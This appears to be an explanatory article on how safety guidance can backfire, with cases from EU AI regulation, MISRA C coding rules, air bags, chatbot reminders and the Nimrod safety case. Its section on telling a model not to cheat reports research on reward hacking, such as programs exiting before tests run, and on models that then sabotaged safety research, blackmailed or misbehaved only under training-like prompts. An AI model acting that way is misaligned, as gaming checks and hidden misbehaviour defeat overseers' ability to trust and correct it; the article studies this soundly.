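# How AI safety guidance can make systems less safe

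## What safety guidance is and how it could make a system less safe

Safety guidance is any written instruction, mandatory or voluntary, to people or an AI model on how to keep a system safe. It includes laws, technical standards, company policies and checklists. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have relied on safety guidance for decades, and in recent years governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written many such instructions for artificial intelligence.

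People write safety guidance to reduce danger, but it can have the opposite effect. An extra safeguard it recommends may fail in a way nobody considered. A hospital may use a product on patients unlike any its makers had in mind because the product has a certificate. Guidance backfires when a system or its use ends up more dangerous than it would have been without the guidance.

### The kinds of guidance

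The European Union's AI Act is a law backed by penalties. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Lawmakers amended it in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028.

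A technical standard provides detail that a law leaves out. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard written to support the AI Act. The two European standards bodies published the standard in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company governs, controls and documents its development of AI. Companies don't have to follow it, but the authorities presume that those that do also comply with the matching parts of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, dates this presumption from 14 October 2026.

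Other guidance has no such legal force. The best-known voluntary risk framework is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a general method for finding and handling risks. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) expects developers of safety-critical systems to start from existing techniques such as these, but warns that they may not be enough when machine learning is itself a safety component.

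AI companies also write guidance for themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests its strongest models for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar document, which it calls a Safety and Security Framework. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a developer's written statement of how its AI models should behave. Developers use model specifications in shaping their models, so it matters how both the models and the staff apply them.

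Checklists are the most practical form of safety guidance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from the European Commission's digital department, contains a checklist for one measure of the Code. The measure requires a company to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance.

### Making a system safe and justifying confidence in it

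*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Nobody can observe that freedom directly, so engineers also do work called assurance to justify confidence that a system is safe. They often present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

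Making a system safer and providing assurance that it is safe are easy to confuse because the same people do both, often on the same day. Fitting a guard to a saw makes the saw safer. Testing the guard and filing the results gives other people grounds for confidence but doesn't itself make the saw any less dangerous. Assurance improves safety only when people act on it, for instance by replacing a guard that a test has shown to be weak.

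Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, draw a similar distinction within organisations between "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is managing safety, and the "safety of work", meaning the actual prevention of injury. They argue that because prevention is extremely hard to measure, organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead. Safety work can still serve a purpose when it prevents no injuries, in their view, because an organisation that could not convince outsiders it was doing enough would be unable to carry on its business. This helps to explain how a procedure can stay in use for years without anyone knowing whether it protects people.

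Safety also depends on the setting in which a system is used. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that hazards, the circumstances that can lead to harm, lie in the environment. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unsafe at any AUC* how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing had not told pilots about, and fatal accidents followed.

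A system can be unsafe even when every part does what its designers specified. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, investigators have traced failures in modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and no accident has come from a failure to check that the system met its requirements. Kroll and colleagues apply the point to AI. A model's benchmark scores, including scores for "safety" or "alignment", describe a component, and good scores do not establish that a hospital or a bank can use the model safely. An AI model's setting is also unusually likely to change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification, with AI systems that keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools, sometimes outside the control of the organisation that runs them. A rule that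 reduces danger in one product may therefore have no effect in another, or may make it more dangerous.

### What counts as a backfire

Safety guidance should be judged against how safe the same system would be, in the same setting, without it. Perfect safety is the wrong standard, because an accident under a rule doesn't show that the rule made the system less safe. There might have been three accidents without it. Comparing with the year before the rule can also mislead, because technology, staff and customers have changed since then.

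Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, state the comparison formally. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and a second adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, safety brings in revenue, and the two share that revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety, θ. If β(θ) is the safety of the finished product under that minimum, and β(0) its safety with no regulation, the rule backfires when

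β(θ) < β(0).

A minimum safety requirement can make a product less safe. Suppose that all the cost and revenue constants in the model equal 1 and that the two companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the first company raises safety to 0.25 and the second raises it to 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires only the second company to reach at least 0.49. The first company can stop spending on safety, because it knows that the second must reach 0.49 and will still make a small profit by doing so. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the first company is better off.

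The loss in this example is tiny, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple form in which the companies share revenue, some minimum a little below the unregulated level will backfire if it binds only the second company. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, and suitable minimums on both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. These results are theoretical and don't measure the effects of any actual law. They do show that a minimum can backfire without bad faith or disobedience, since both companies in the model comply fully.

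Guidance can fail without backfiring. Useless guidance leaves the danger unchanged. Costly guidance wastes money, but it makes the system less safe only if that money would otherwise have paid for better protection. Guidance that a company ignores usually changes nothing, but publishing it can still do harm, because customers who believe the company follows it may relax their own precautions.

Guidance backfires, as defined here, only if it creates more danger than it removes, so adding a hazard is not enough by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who install a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay and must then consider the hazards of that system failing. The aircraft may well be safer overall despite those new hazards.

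### The path from text to outcome

Safety guidance affects the world through a series of steps, and something can go wrong at each one. Someone writes the guidance, someone else interprets it, people do work in response, that work shapes a system, and other people use the system, which may cause harm.

The AI Act requires data to have "appropriate statistical properties". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, observed that the Act did not specify further what this means and left companies to judge this with the help of standards. Suppose a company makes a program to rank hospital patients by how urgently they need care. Its staff decide that the training data should match the national population by age and sex. They measure the proportions, correct them, write a report and train the program, which a hospital then buys.

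Checkbox compliance, which is meeting the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose, begins when people interpret the requirement. They may focus on balancing age and sex because these are easy to count and a balanced table looks good in a report, but the danger may lie elsewhere. Kroll and colleagues describe a real American program that used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. Because Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Perfectly balancing the data by age and sex would not have corrected this error.

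The team misdirects its effort when it spends weeks balancing the data without examining the choice of cost as a measure. Whether this makes the program less safe depends on what the team would otherwise have done with the time, which an outsider can rarely know.

Work done to meet a safety requirement can create new hazards when it changes the system. To correct the proportions, the engineers might add records from a second hospital whose nurses grade urgency differently. The program would then learn from a mixture of two scales, a fault resulting directly from the requirement.

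False assurance, or confidence that the evidence does not support, does harm after the safety work is finished, by changing how people use the system. A report may not make the program itself any worse, but if the hospital reads the report as proof of safety and stops having a nurse check the rankings, patients are in more danger than before. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) found historical cases in which safety activities gave unwarranted assurance. They see the same thing both in everyday safety work and in hindsight after accidents.

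Finally, a rule can fail or conflict with another when conditions change. For example, an epidemic may fill the wards with patients whom the old proportions do not represent. The problem starts in the text, because its writers assumed a certain setting, but the harm appears only in use. Conflicts are likely when there are many guidance documents. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) drew on 52 such documents containing more than 7,700 recommendations, which their research centre had condensed to 258. They report that recommendations from different sources often overlap and sometimes conflict. Many also set high-level goals without the details needed to carry them out, which leaves the real decisions to whoever interprets them.

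### Why the net effect is seldom known

To know whether guidance made a system less safe, researchers would have to compare it with the same system built and used without the guidance, but nobody builds an airliner twice for that comparison. Counting accidents doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) notes that safety-critical software must be so good that its makers expect no failures in operation, so researchers cannot evaluate a standard by measuring how much failures have fallen.

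Developers and regulators often treat software as fit for a dangerous job because it conforms to a standard, although little is known about whether such standards work. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2015) call this reliance an unplanned experiment. It is an experiment because people put the software into service and learn only later whether it was safe, and it is unplanned because nobody has arranged to collect the data needed to find out.

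Part of the trouble is that "work" has several meanings. From a workshop in 2014, Graydon and Holloway drew four:

- A standard may reduce and limit the uncertainty in a claim about how the software behaves or what it contributes to safety. This is the sense that matters most for deciding whether to put a system into service, and they judged that too little was known to say of any standard that it works or fails in this way.
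- It may make developers less likely to commit particular mistakes, or more likely to catch them. A standard can succeed at this and still miss the mistakes that come with a new technology.
- It may raise competence, by teaching good practice or by keeping incapable firms out of the market.
- It may give certifiers leverage. If an assessor can recognise an unsafe design and refuse approval, even a vaguely worded standard can improve safety.

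A standard could do well in one sense and badly in another. For example, it might exclude incompetent firms but also make customers trust the remaining ones too much. It also matters whether researchers study the text of a standard or how firms apply it. Anyone who can afford a copy can study the text, but two firms may interpret it so differently that the text reveals little about what either does. Studying how firms apply the standard would capture those differences, but it requires records that companies are reluctant to release.

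Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced by the usual argument for standards, which points to the safety records of industries that use them, such as aviation's excellent one. Careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software, in which case their care would explain the record. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without standards. No one has properly measured the link between conformance and safety, either. Serious accidents in many systems are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency, standards change between versions, and there are stories of lenient assessors. A standard that protected people in the past may also do less for a newer system with more complex software or more autonomy.

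Modern aircraft have had no accidents caused by failures of verification, which is strong evidence that the industry's practice as a whole does something right. This record doesn't show how much the written standards contributed, but that uncertainty isn't evidence that they do harm. Researchers have had more success with smaller questions, such as whether particular coding rules in MISRA C, a standard for software written in C, are associated with fewer faults. Reviewers can also look for weaknesses in a draft, and researchers can run field trials to compare results with and without a rule.

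AI safety standards have hardly any track record. The first standard supporting the AI Act gained legal effect in October 2026, more than a year before the first high-risk rules will apply, and the European Parliament's briefing lists the remaining high-risk standards as still in development. If regulators want to know later whether these standards made AI systems safer, they will need to start collecting data on how companies build and use the systems before the rules apply.

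## Requirements that create new faults or hazards

Guidance backfires most directly when a measure it requires does more harm than good. This can happen even when people understand the rule and follow it. Engineers who change a working program to comply with a rule may introduce a fault, and a safety device may injure the person it is meant to protect. Researchers have come close to measuring both the benefit and the harm of the MISRA C coding rules.

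### Coding rules and the cost of corrections

Many devices with built-in computers, including cars and televisions, run programs written in C. The language permits some constructions whose results it doesn't define. The statement a[i] = ++i, for example, both uses and changes i, and the outcome depends on which the computer does first. *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005) puts the frequency of such constructions at about one in every 7,000 lines. In 1998, a group of car-industry companies based in Britain published MISRA C, a set of rules to steer programmers away from dangerous constructions. The 2004 edition has 141 rules. Companies usually check their code with a tool that lists every violation, and the list can be very long.

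Correcting a violation of a coding standard changes the program, and any change can introduce a fault. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, Boogerd and Moonen (2008) studied whether violations were worth correcting. They analysed 214 versions, from August 2006 to June 2007, of driver software developed at the chip maker NXP. The software contained about 91,000 lines of C and was for a small card that let a phone receive television broadcasts. The programmers had not used a coding standard, which suited the study because a team that followed MISRA C would have removed most of the violations the researchers wanted to examine.

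The researchers traced each violation through the successive versions. If a programmer changed or deleted the offending line while fixing a known fault, the violation counted as a hit. If the line changed for some other reason, or survived to the end of the project, the violation counted as a false alarm. Fault fixes touched 17% of all the lines in the project's history, so a line chosen at random would have a 17% chance of being a hit.

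The code violated 72 of the 141 rules. Only 11 of the 72 did better than random choice at marking faulty lines, and 29 never marked one. Boogerd and Moonen count nine of the 11 as statistically significant, but the evidence for some of these is thin. Four of the nine had just two violations each, one of them on a faulty line, and two lines chosen at random would include at least one faulty line about 31% of the time. The evidence is much better for one other rule, which had 258 violations, 26% of them on faulty lines. Another rule had 817 violations, only 1% of them on faulty lines.

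A short calculation turns hit rates into an estimate of the effect on the program. Suppose that programmers correct N violations. Let p be the chance that a violation marks a real fault, which the correction then removes, and let q be the chance that a correction adds a new fault. The corrections remove Np faults and add Nq, so the number of faults changes by

Nq − Np = N(q − p).

The program gets worse whenever q is larger than p. In the NXP project, the most promising rules were those whose violations tended to rise and fall with the number of known faults. Their combined hit rate, p, was 0.07. For q, Boogerd and Moonen used 0.15, from a study of software maintenance that Adams published in an IBM journal in 1984. With these values, 1,000 corrections remove 70 faults and add 150, leaving the program with 80 more faults.

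Likewise, correcting violations of a single rule reduces faults only if that rule's p is higher than q. At a q of 0.15, 61 of the 72 rules fail this test, and the 29 rules without hits would fail it at any q above zero. Boogerd and Moonen conclude that following the whole standard might have made this software less reliable.

Hatton had reached a similar conclusion with other data. He checked seven commercial packages, about 135,000 lines in total, against both editions of MISRA C. The 2004 revision was meant to reduce false alarms but cut them by only 29%, leaving about 35 for every genuine fault. That makes p about 0.03, so correcting every violation would help only if fewer than three corrections in 100 went wrong. One of his examples is a 2004 rule that forbids storing the number 1.5 in an ordinary single-precision variable because this involves an automatic conversion, even though the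 conversion is entirely safe.

No one in either study corrected all the violations in a program and then counted the faults, so the 80 extra faults are a prediction, which depends heavily on q. Adams measured q for fault repairs, but many MISRA C corrections are simpler, such as adding braces around the body of a loop. If q were only 2%, 1,000 corrections would remove 70 faults and add 20, and the rules would be worth enforcing.

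The value of p is uncertain too. Boogerd and Moonen call their method conservative, since a violation still present at the end counts as a false alarm even if it marks a fault that nobody had found. The method also misses faults, such as a forgotten check, that programmers fixed only by adding lines. But it could also overestimate p, because a hit shows only that a line changed during a fix, not that the violation caused the fault.

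The calculation also applies only to existing code. Programmers who follow the rules from the start have nothing to correct later, so they avoid the risk that q measures. Irrelevant rules may still do harm, since Hatton argues that they distract programmers from more important matters, such as whether the algorithm is right. But a rule that would damage an existing program could be harmless or useful in a new one.

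*Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults Within and Across Software Versions* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) repeats the work on a larger and more mature NXP television program, and estimates the rate of new faults from the project itself instead of borrowing it. The code violated 88 rules. Ten of them had hit rates significantly above the estimated rate, and about half had no hits. A single rule accounted for 83% of violations. Only one rule performed well in both projects, even though the same company ran them. The researchers therefore advise teams to start with a few rules that suit the product and add others that prove good at finding faults.

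These figures describe the 2004 edition. MISRA has since revised the rules, and a later edition could have a much better hit rate. The advice to select rules doesn't depend on the edition, because the useful rules differed between the two NXP projects even with the same edition.

### Air bags and the people the test left out

A physical safety device can cause harm in the same way. The American air bag rule led to deaths, and they were counted. In 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required carmakers to phase in automatic protection, either air bags or automatic seat belts. It had a good reason, since only 14% of drivers wore a seat belt in 1983, according to NHTSA's 2010 review *Special Crash Investigations*. Congress went further in 1991 and required front air bags in all new cars from September 1997, and in light trucks a year later.

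Carmakers had to show in a crash test that their air bags would protect an occupant who was not wearing a seat belt. To stop an unbelted adult in a serious crash, an air bag has to inflate very quickly and forcefully. It hits a child sitting close to it, or a short driver who has pulled the seat forward, with the same force.

NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by a front air bag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. Its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed deaths in minor or moderate crashes up to January 2008: 180 children, 91 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Twenty-eight of the children were in rear-facing child seats, which put an infant's head right next to the bag. Many other victims were unbelted and had slid forward when the driver braked.

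Air bags saved far more people than they killed, so the rule as a whole did not backfire. In late 1996 NHTSA estimated that they had saved 1,664 lives, 164 of them passengers, and it had found 31 crashes in which a passenger air bag had killed a child. By mid-2008 its estimate of lives saved was 27,022. NHTSA calculated the number of lives saved from how much air bags reduce the risk of death, but even with a large error in that calculation, the lives saved would far outnumber the deaths. Most of the people saved were drivers, though, while most of those killed were children.

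The extra force in the earlier air bags killed children without any measurable benefit to adults. In March 1997 NHTSA began to accept a different test, in which carmakers mounted the equipment on a sled instead of driving a car into a barrier. This allowed them to make air bags less powerful. Peak pressure fell by 13 to 16%, and the rate at which it rose fell by 24 to 30%. NHTSA compared crash records up to 2004 and found that children aged 12 and under who sat in front were 45% less likely to die in a frontal crash with the newer bags. The risk for drivers and older passengers did not change significantly.

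This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for MISRA C because it compares what happened to people under two versions of a requirement. Both groups of cars had air bags, so the comparison doesn't establish whether a child in the front seat would have been better off with an early air bag or with none.

Parents' behaviour changed in the same years. In 1996, 78% of parents in one survey thought it safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an air bag, and by 2002 only 18% did. In crash records from three states, the share of children aged three or under riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001. This change explains part of the fall in deaths. It is less likely to explain the 45% difference in risk, which concerns children who were still riding in front.

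NHTSA kept requiring air bags but corrected the standards they had to meet. A rule issued in 2000 required carmakers to make air bags less dangerous to children and small adults, and by September 2007 it covered all new light vehicles. NHTSA confirmed two deaths caused by air bags in 2007 and one in 2008, all in older models. Carmakers had kept building the more powerful bags into new cars during the six years between the first confirmed death and the 1997 change to the test.

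### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some AI rules require measures that seem harmless. People increasingly use chatbots for company and help with emotional problems, and lawmakers worry about the effects on users' health. WUWM (2026), a public radio station in Milwaukee, reports that states including New York and California want companies to remind users that the chatbot is not a real person. Such policies call for regular or even constant reminders.

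Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in a February 2026 journal article that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could do harm. Part of their case is that the benefit may be small. *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a summary from Laestadius's university, UW-Milwaukee, quotes her as saying that it would be a mistake to expect reminders to give much protection to people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, since they already know what the reminder tells them.

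The rest of the argument concerns people in distress who have nobody else to talk to. The reminder may appear while they are describing a crisis. According to The Independent's account of the argument, they may then be upset both by the original problem and by the thought of being separate from the thing they are confiding in. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo still think reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they want researchers to find out when companies should send or pause them.

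There is very little evidence either way. The article is an opinion paper, and MSUToday (2026), a publication of Campos-Castillo's university, says the article calls for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence on chatbots. Nobody has measured how often a reminder helps or hurts, which are the rates needed for a calculation like the one for MISRA C.

The objection also applies to some users much more than to others. A reminder might help a person who has begun to believe that a chatbot is human, or a child who isn't sure. An average over all users could hide serious harm to a small group, just as the total for air bags hid the harm to children. Legislators could reasonably respond by testing different wordings and timings, but the objection doesn't yet show that reminders make chatbots more dangerous.

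### Telling a model not to cheat

Researchers have run experiments on a similar problem in the training of AI models. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and an automatic check rewards success. The model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the check, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program can make the program stop before the tests run, so that no test fails.

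In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a habit of cheating can lead to other bad behaviour. They trained models on coding tasks from the company's own production training, in which cheating was possible. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also tried to sabotage safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. The Anthropic team then used a technique called inoculation prompting, adding a line to the training prompt that said cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the other bad behaviour.

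The usual explanation is that when the prompt forbids cheating but the check rewards it, the model earns its reward by disobeying. It may then learn to ignore instructions that it associates with good behaviour, including in other tasks. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can cheat without disobeying. An instruction not to cheat could therefore be worse than no instruction if training continues to reward cheating.

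In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in a simpler form of training, in which models imitate fixed examples. Some of the examples were programs that passed a visible test by returning a stored answer but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts explicitly asked for such programs, the models later cheated less under ordinary prompts. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings they tried, but small differences in wording mattered. In one setting, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" removed much of the effect.

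Three outside groups have since looked for Anthropic's result in reinforcement learning on other models, and they disagree.

Jose and Stastny confirmed that giving a model permission to cheat can keep it from becoming more misaligned. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time, and they had become more misaligned on evaluations that included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. When a prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the models cheated but scored about the same on those evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers ran each of these conditions five times.

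*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compared six versions of the prompt on a small open model. Some forbade cheating, some allowed or requested it, and others were neutral. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the prompt encouraged it. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, the permissive prompts produced the highest rates, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. But each prompt had only one training run, and in a reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error make it hard to say much about the comparison.

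Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, tried to make models that had already learned to cheat behave worse by adding emphatic prohibitions to their training prompts. One prohibition called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Cheating dropped for a while and then returned, while results on tests for wider misalignment hardly changed. This counts against the idea that a prohibition always spreads bad behaviour, but it isn't a full test, because the models had learned to cheat before the prohibitions were added. They had also shown almost no wider misalignment to begin with, possibly because nearly all the training tasks involved software engineering.

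In at least two sets of experiments, permitting cheating prevented some of the harm that followed from rewarding it. The evidence doesn't establish that forbidding cheating backfires. To show that, researchers would have to compare a prohibition with a prompt that doesn't mention cheating. The UK institute made that comparison, but with too few runs to be conclusive.

Giving a model permission to misbehave during training may create a new hazard. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with inoculation prompts could look well behaved on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even some prompts with the opposite meaning triggered the misbehavior. The researchers trained the models to imitate examples rather than using reinforcement learning. When they moved closer to Anthropic's conditions,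 by training a model on its own answers or by including written reasoning, the problem shrank but did not disappear. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, and still consider the method potentially worthwhile if developers know about this weakness.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission through training documents rather than the prompt, and this backfired. Before reinforcement learning began, they trained the model on roughly 56,000 artificial articles and other documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score, where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36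 for five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked better.

A guideline that required every training prompt to forbid cheating would look harmless in a review, and so would one that required developers to explain to the model why cheating is acceptable. Either could have no effect or the wrong effect, depending on the model and on where the text appears. Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by closing the loopholes in the task. When Jose and Stastny did this with their programming problems, the models did not learn to cheat and showed less misalignment, with no special wording in the prompt. Where a developer can't close every loophole, the conflicting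 results are a good reason to test several wordings on the model being trained, including a prompt that doesn't mention cheating.

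## Tests and safety documents that raise confidence without reducing danger

False assurance does harm when a required test or safety document reveals little about whether a system is safe, yet leads people to rely on the system more than they otherwise would.

### How a weak test can increase harm

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any real test. Suppose that 20% of systems of a certain type are unsafe. A required test passes 95% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones, and developers withdraw any system that fails. Out of 100 systems, 76 safe ones and 16 unsafe ones pass, so the chance that a system on the market is unsafe is

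16 / (76 + 16) ≈ 17.4%.

Without the test it would have been 20%. Now suppose that customers use a system twice as much once it has passed, and that harm rises in proportion to use. The expected harm per deployed system, as a multiple of what it would be without the test, is

2 × 17.4% / 20% ≈ 1.74,

a rise of about 74%. Total harm rises by 60%, which is less because the test has kept four unsafe systems off the market.

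Harm per use has fallen by 13%, so the extra use may still be worthwhile. For example, a hospital might reasonably accept more total errors if a program lets it treat twice as many patients. The outcome is clearly worse when people drop another safeguard because the system passed the test.

The same reasoning gives a break-even point. Let P be the share of all systems that pass and b the share of unsafe systems that pass. Passing multiplies the chance that a system is unsafe by b/P. If use grows by a factor m, expected harm per deployed system rises whenever

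m > P/b.

In the example, P/b is 0.92/0.80, or 1.15, so an increase in use of more than 15% outweighs the benefit of the test. If the test passed only 10% of unsafe systems, P/b would be 7.8, and use would have to grow almost eightfold to outweigh the benefit. A useless test, which passes safe and unsafe systems at the same rate, has a P/b of 1, so any extra use it leads to adds to the expected harm.

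Rae and Alexander call the extreme case "probative blindness", where a safety activity provides assurance even though it could not have revealed the danger. (Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something.) For example, a review might check whether engineers have filled in every row of a hazard list, but never whether the list is missing a hazard. Rae and Alexander describe the problem's characteristics and causes so that organisations can look for it in their current safety work. A simple way to start is to ask what result a test or review would have given if the system had been dangerous.

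### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning.

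*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a government inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, concludes that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and met a hot-air duct. Designers had put the duct and the fuel system dangerously close together through changes made between about 1969 and 1989.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which regulations had required for military aircraft since September 2002. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

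Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included the fire hazard from the duct, H73. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team, which had not read the reports carefully, then rated the duct hazard "Tolerable".

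Unlike with a blind test, anyone who read the engineers' reports could have seen that they had identified the hazard that probably killed the crew, and that nobody had finished assessing it. The false assurance came from two organisations signing off the work without examining it.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. But to show that the actual safety case backfired, we would need to compare it with having no safety case at all. The design flaws were decades old and would have existed without one. So would much of the complacency, since the people involved already assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

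The safety case could still have made matters worse by discouraging people from looking further. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". He also found that the handover meetings had given the project team and QinetiQ a false sense of security. The evidence for false assurance is therefore strong, but nobody can tell whether someone would have dealt with the duct in time without the safety case.

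The false assurance also seems to have affected managers more than crews. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. Most of them therefore can't have taken more risks because of it, but they also had no chance to correct it, although they knew the aircraft best.

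In the speech, Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases of the time as "positively dangerous" and traces similar complaints to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Yet Haddon-Cave also calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them, making them shorter, writing them in-house with help from operators and maintainers, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

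Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) work on safety cases themselves, but in *Safety Cases* they describe the evidence that the method generally improves safety as poor. The main review of its effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and they regard accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They also think a safety case very likely has some effect, if only because it costs money that probably comes out of other safety work. They want researchers to test competing explanations of what safety cases do, including some that are quite negative.

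### Whether people take more risks when they feel protected

The second step towards harm is that people rely more on a system they believe to be safe. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar response, called risk compensation, mostly on the roads. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, published by the economist Sam Peltzman in 1975, made the best-known claim. Engineering studies had implied that American road deaths would be 20% higher without legally required safety devices in cars. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset virtually all of this benefit. His data over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

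Later studies have mostly found smaller effects or none. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared belt use and deaths across American states as the laws changed. Greater belt use reduced total deaths, but by less than the government had estimated. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in those deaths.

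Research on cycling supports the same conclusion. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets lead cyclists to take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

These findings are a good reason to doubt that safety measures are usually self-defeating, but they are less reassuring about weak tests. A seat belt protects even a careless driver, so drivers would have to become much more careless before the belt did more harm than good. A useless test gives no protection, so even a slight loss of caution leaves people worse off.

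Organisations may also respond more strongly than drivers do. A hospital that buys only certified products will go from not using a product to using it fully once it is certified, whether or not any doctor feels safer. The purchasing rule causes this increase, so studies of drivers can't show how large it will be. To find out, researchers would have to record how much organisations use a system, and which other precautions they keep, before and after it is certified.

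### Safety cases for AI

Some AI developers have adopted the safety case from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has made them a research topic. Much of this work concerns catastrophic dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers or helps someone build a weapon. Feakins and colleagues call these documents alignment safety cases and think they leave out important parts of the original method.

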